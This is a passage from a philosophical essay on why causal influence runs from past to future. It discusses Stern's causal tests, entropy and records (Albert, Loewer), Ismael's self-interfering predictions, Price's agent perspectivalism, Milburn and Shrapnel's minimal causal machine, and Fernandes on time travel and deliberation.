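Stern applies this to dominance reasoning, in which an agent picks the option that she prefers in every possible state of the world. A student who dislikes studying may prefer not to study if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail. He shouldn't conclude that he may as well not study, because studying affects whether he passes. He can check whether dominance reasoning is safe by asking whether studying is correlated with passing for some possible past. He doesn't need the controversial probabilities for his own interventions. In Newcomb's problem, the assumption directly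 implies that the agent's act can't be a cause of what the boxes contain, because the predictor filled them before she acted.

Stern's tests require that the model omit no common causes and give every combination of values a positive probability. The second requirement excludes determinism, and the review case shows why. If the variables include the academic's mood as well as his character, the two together fix his answer. Once we hold everything before Monday's answer fixed, the answer can't vary or correlate with anything, so the test wrongly implies that it has no effects. The test gives the right result only if the model leaves out his mood. The tests also assume that causes come before their effects, without explaining why they do.

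### Entropy and records

The basic laws of classical physics work equally well in both directions of time, so they don't explain it either. The philosopher David Albert adds two further principles. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, summarises his account as follows:

- the laws of motion, which are symmetric in time;
- a statistical postulate, which assigns probabilities to the microscopic arrangements that fit a given large-scale state;
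- the Past Hypothesis, on which the universe was in a state of very low entropy in the distant past.

Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a large-scale state. A glass of lukewarm water has higher entropy than the ice and warm water it came from. Together, the three principles make it overwhelmingly probable that entropy rises after the low-entropy beginning.

They also explain why the world contains records of the past. Tracks on a slope show which way a skier went, but no present trace shows which way the next one will go. A photograph shows how somebody looked twenty years ago, even if we know nothing about her life since. To guess how she will look in twenty years, we have to start from how she looks now and consider everything likely to happen to her in the meantime.

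Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer also use records to explain control. When they consider what would follow if an agent acted differently, they hold fixed whatever is recorded in the rest of the present. Since the present is full of records of the past, the past can hardly vary with the act, while much of the future can. On this account, the academic's influence runs towards Friday because of how the universe began, whether or not he has reached Monday yet.

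### Predictions that interfere with what they predict

Physicists can use entropy to explain why we know less about the future than about the past, but Ismael thinks this isn't enough to explain why the future seems open. She takes this point from the physicist Roger Penrose, who wrote that we need to explain why we feel we can affect the future, not why it is hard to guess. Her own explanation adds that agents are part of the world they represent.

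In Ismael's simplest example, we fill a computer with facts and ask it, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" It can't answer correctly, though any other computer could, and so could the same one at another time. More information wouldn't help, because giving the answer changes the fact in question. Ismael calls this negative interference. In another example, you can win $10,000 by predicting which way a switch will go, but the switch receives your prediction first and goes the other way. Interference can also be positive, as when an influential analyst's prediction that a share will rise makes it rise.

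An agent who predicts what she will do can use the prediction as a reason to do something else. Ismael imagines someone who spends all night settling on the cautious choice, hears her partner say he knew she would, and angrily does the opposite. Until an agent has acted, she can't treat the future as already fixed. This interference between prediction and act is strongest for her own movements and weakens further away, so it doesn't stop her from predicting an eclipse. Self-reference has no direction in time. The direction comes from entropy, because the interference spreads through the traces an act leaves, and those lie in the future.

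Ismael denies that this openness is an illusion caused by ignorance. Even under deterministic laws, an agent who knew every detail of her past light cone (the events from which a signal could have reached her) could not deduce her future, because events outside the cone also help determine it. Ismael adds that insofar as a person's thoughts are part of the world, no complete state of the world exists for that person independently of those thoughts.

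The argument is stronger for some predictions than for others. The computer fails only on a question designed to defeat it, and it could safely answer the same question about "yes". If the academic predicts that he will write on Friday, and hearing the prediction gives him no wish to prove it wrong, the prediction can be stable even though he could overturn it.

### Observers who can't act

Price, in *The practical arrow*, objects that an observer who refers to itself is not yet an agent. He adapts the angels who watch the people of Berlin in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. In his version, each angel sits on one person's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do. The angel's presence unsettles the person in unpredictable ways, so some predictions undermine themselves, but the angel still doesn't want or choose anything. Price calls a mind that is related to its own body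 in this way an IGNUS, an "information gathering but not utilising system". It refers to itself, and its presence interferes with what it predicts. It can work out that if its body crosses a beach, footprints will follow. But it can't cross the beach in order to leave footprints, and it has no sense of controlling anything.

Price thinks Ismael would accept this, since her argument assumes agents from the start. He finds her persuasive on why we can affect the future, but his main objection is that she hasn't explained why we can't affect the past in the same sense. Acts are evidence about earlier events as well as later ones. If people who grew up in Berlin have a taste for a certain doughnut, one of the angels may hope that the woman he loves will choose it, because that would show she is a Berliner. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there, even if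 she had forgotten where she grew up.

One explanation of why influence runs from act to consequence is that agents like us deliberate before we act. Suppose people raised in Berlin tend to crave doughnuts. If we decide to raise a child in Berlin, the craving may well follow. If we instead decide to give an adult the craving, our action replaces its usual origin, so the craving is no longer evidence of a Berlin childhood. Our choices therefore break correlations with what came earlier but leave correlations with what comes later. If this explanation is right, Ramsey's remark that a present choice gives the chooser no evidence about the past depends on the chooser's orientation in time.

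Price therefore holds that the direction of causation reflects the direction of agents. He accepts that our own direction presumably comes from the growth of entropy, but thinks the two could differ. The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined intelligent trees that can watch but not act, in a world where saplings shrink into pips and apples leap up to their branches. Such observers would explain events by what came afterwards. Price adds agents who act from outside on a virtual world like this. Their influence would run from their acts to what came later by their own clocks, against the direction in which entropy grows in the virtual world.

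A defender of the entropy account can reply that agents don't need to break correlations with the past if the present already does. According to *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, given a low-entropy beginning, the present large-scale state of the world screens off the past from our interventions. Once we hold fixed what the academic is like now, his answer would then be no evidence about how he behaved last year. But this works only if the large-scale state includes what he is like now. If his diligence lies in microscopic details of his brain, his answer may still be evidence about last year. Price's explanation has a similar weakness, because the academic's deliberation breaks the link with his character only if his character doesn't also influence his deliberation.

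### A machine that faces one way

Price's account requires agents with a direction in time, which can be described in physical terms. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a minimal "causal agent", a machine with sensors, actuators (parts that act on the world), a memory that records the activity of both, and a component that learns how the two records are related. It runs on a source of low-entropy energy.

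In Milburn and Shrapnel's example, a machine fires particles at a small hill of potential energy. Slow particles roll back, and fast ones go over it and are lost. The machine records which kind it fired and whether the particle returned, and it gets a reward for each return. It starts by firing both kinds equally often, learns that slow particles come back, and then fires mostly those. An outside observer without access to the machine's memory would see only a source of particles whose output has become cooler. Milburn and Shrapnel locate the causal relation in what the machine has learned about its own actions and sensations, which is why they call causation perspectival.

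A sensor waits in a low-energy state until the world does work on it and raises it to a higher one. An actuator waits in a high-energy state until the machine releases it, and then it does work on the world. In one simulation, the waiting sensor spends about ten times as long in its low state as in its high one, and the waiting actuator does the reverse. If we run the equations backwards in time, the two transition rates swap, and every actuator becomes a sensor.

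The machine therefore has a direction without any belief about it. Its construction settles whether firing a particle is something it does or something that happens to it, so it doesn't have to find out. The model doesn't show that causation requires such machines, and an opponent of Price could say that the machine has learned about a hill that was there anyway.

### Records of the future

Fernandes uses time travel to separate the direction of influence from what we normally know. In one case, Tim travels back with a gun to kill his grandfather, who is then a young man. David Lewis argued that Tim is able to do it, although he will fail for some ordinary reason, such as slipping on a banana skin. Fernandes objects that Tim remembers his grandfather as an old man and may have brought photographs. This evidence already settles that his grandfather survives, so on her account of deliberation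 Tim can't reasonably deliberate about killing him.

Similarly, if the academic received next month's journal on Monday, with his review in it, he would have reliable evidence that he was going to accept and write the review. The arrows from accepting to writing and from writing to publication would still run forwards, but he could no longer reasonably deliberate about either act. On Fernandes's account, the future normally seems open to choice partly because we have no records of it.

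Fernandes proposes a rule for counterfactuals about decisions that doesn't mention past or future. We hold fixed whatever the agent's evidence settles independently of her decision, and then consider what her decision would be evidence for. Tim's evidence leaves open whether the gun fires, so under this rule the firing depends on his decision. His evidence already settles that his grandfather survives, so the survival doesn't depend on his decision, and Tim is unable to kill him. The survival does causally depend on what Tim does, even though he is unable to change it. Fernandes accepts this result and thinks it is part of what makes causal loops puzzling. She also thinks that how a counterfactual should be evaluated depends on context, so an onlooker may sensibly say that Tim could have fired and killed his grandfather.

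The case also weakens a common argument against backward causation. Suppose a ritual on the platform seems to make trains leave the previous station on time. A sceptic proposes to phone the station first and perform the ritual only if the train left late. If the sceptic succeeds, the correlation disappears. Fernandes replies that if the correlation is reliable, news of the train is also evidence about whether the sceptic will perform the ritual, so the sceptic can't reasonably deliberate about whether to perform it. This reply defends backward causation against the argument but gives no reason to believe in it.

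In the ordinary review case, Fernandes's rule leaves open the old question of whether deciding to accept is evidence of diligence. The academic's evidence on Monday doesn't settle his character, so the rule doesn't hold his character fixed. Accepting then has a value of 6.67 if the decision is evidence of diligence and 4 if it isn't. Fernandes relies on arguments like Price's to show that a rational agent's decisions aren't evidence about the past, so her rule gives the causal theorist's answer only if those arguments succeed.

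### Using the model without knowing which way one faces

Suppose an agent has the complete review model, arrows included, but doesn't know whether its memories reach towards Monday or towards Friday. It can still work out the result of any intervention, because the do-operator uses the arrows and not the dates. The direction of its memories matters only if it has to find the arrows itself.

An agent that looks for patterns of independence, as Reichenbach, Yudkowsky and Garrabrant do, doesn't need to know which direction time runs, but it can't decide between the two graphs if it has data only on character, answer and writing. With Stern's tests it can, but only if it knows which end of the calendar comes first. If it reads the calendar backwards, the same tests produce the reversed graph. Entropy could correct this mistake, because a film of melting ice shows which end is earlier, whatever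 the viewer's own orientation in time. On Albert and Loewer's account, the agent can therefore discover the direction of influence as it would any other physical fact.

On Price's account, the direction of influence depends on an agent's orientation in time. The agent must have an orientation, as Milburn and Shrapnel's machine does, but it can learn what its acts bring about without knowing that it has one. If two agents with opposite orientations shared a model, one could not safely use the causal arrows that the other had drawn.

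Fernandes's rule doesn't depend on the order of dates either, but it does depend on what evidence the agent has. The rule leaves Friday's writing open when applied on Monday and holds it fixed when applied on Saturday.
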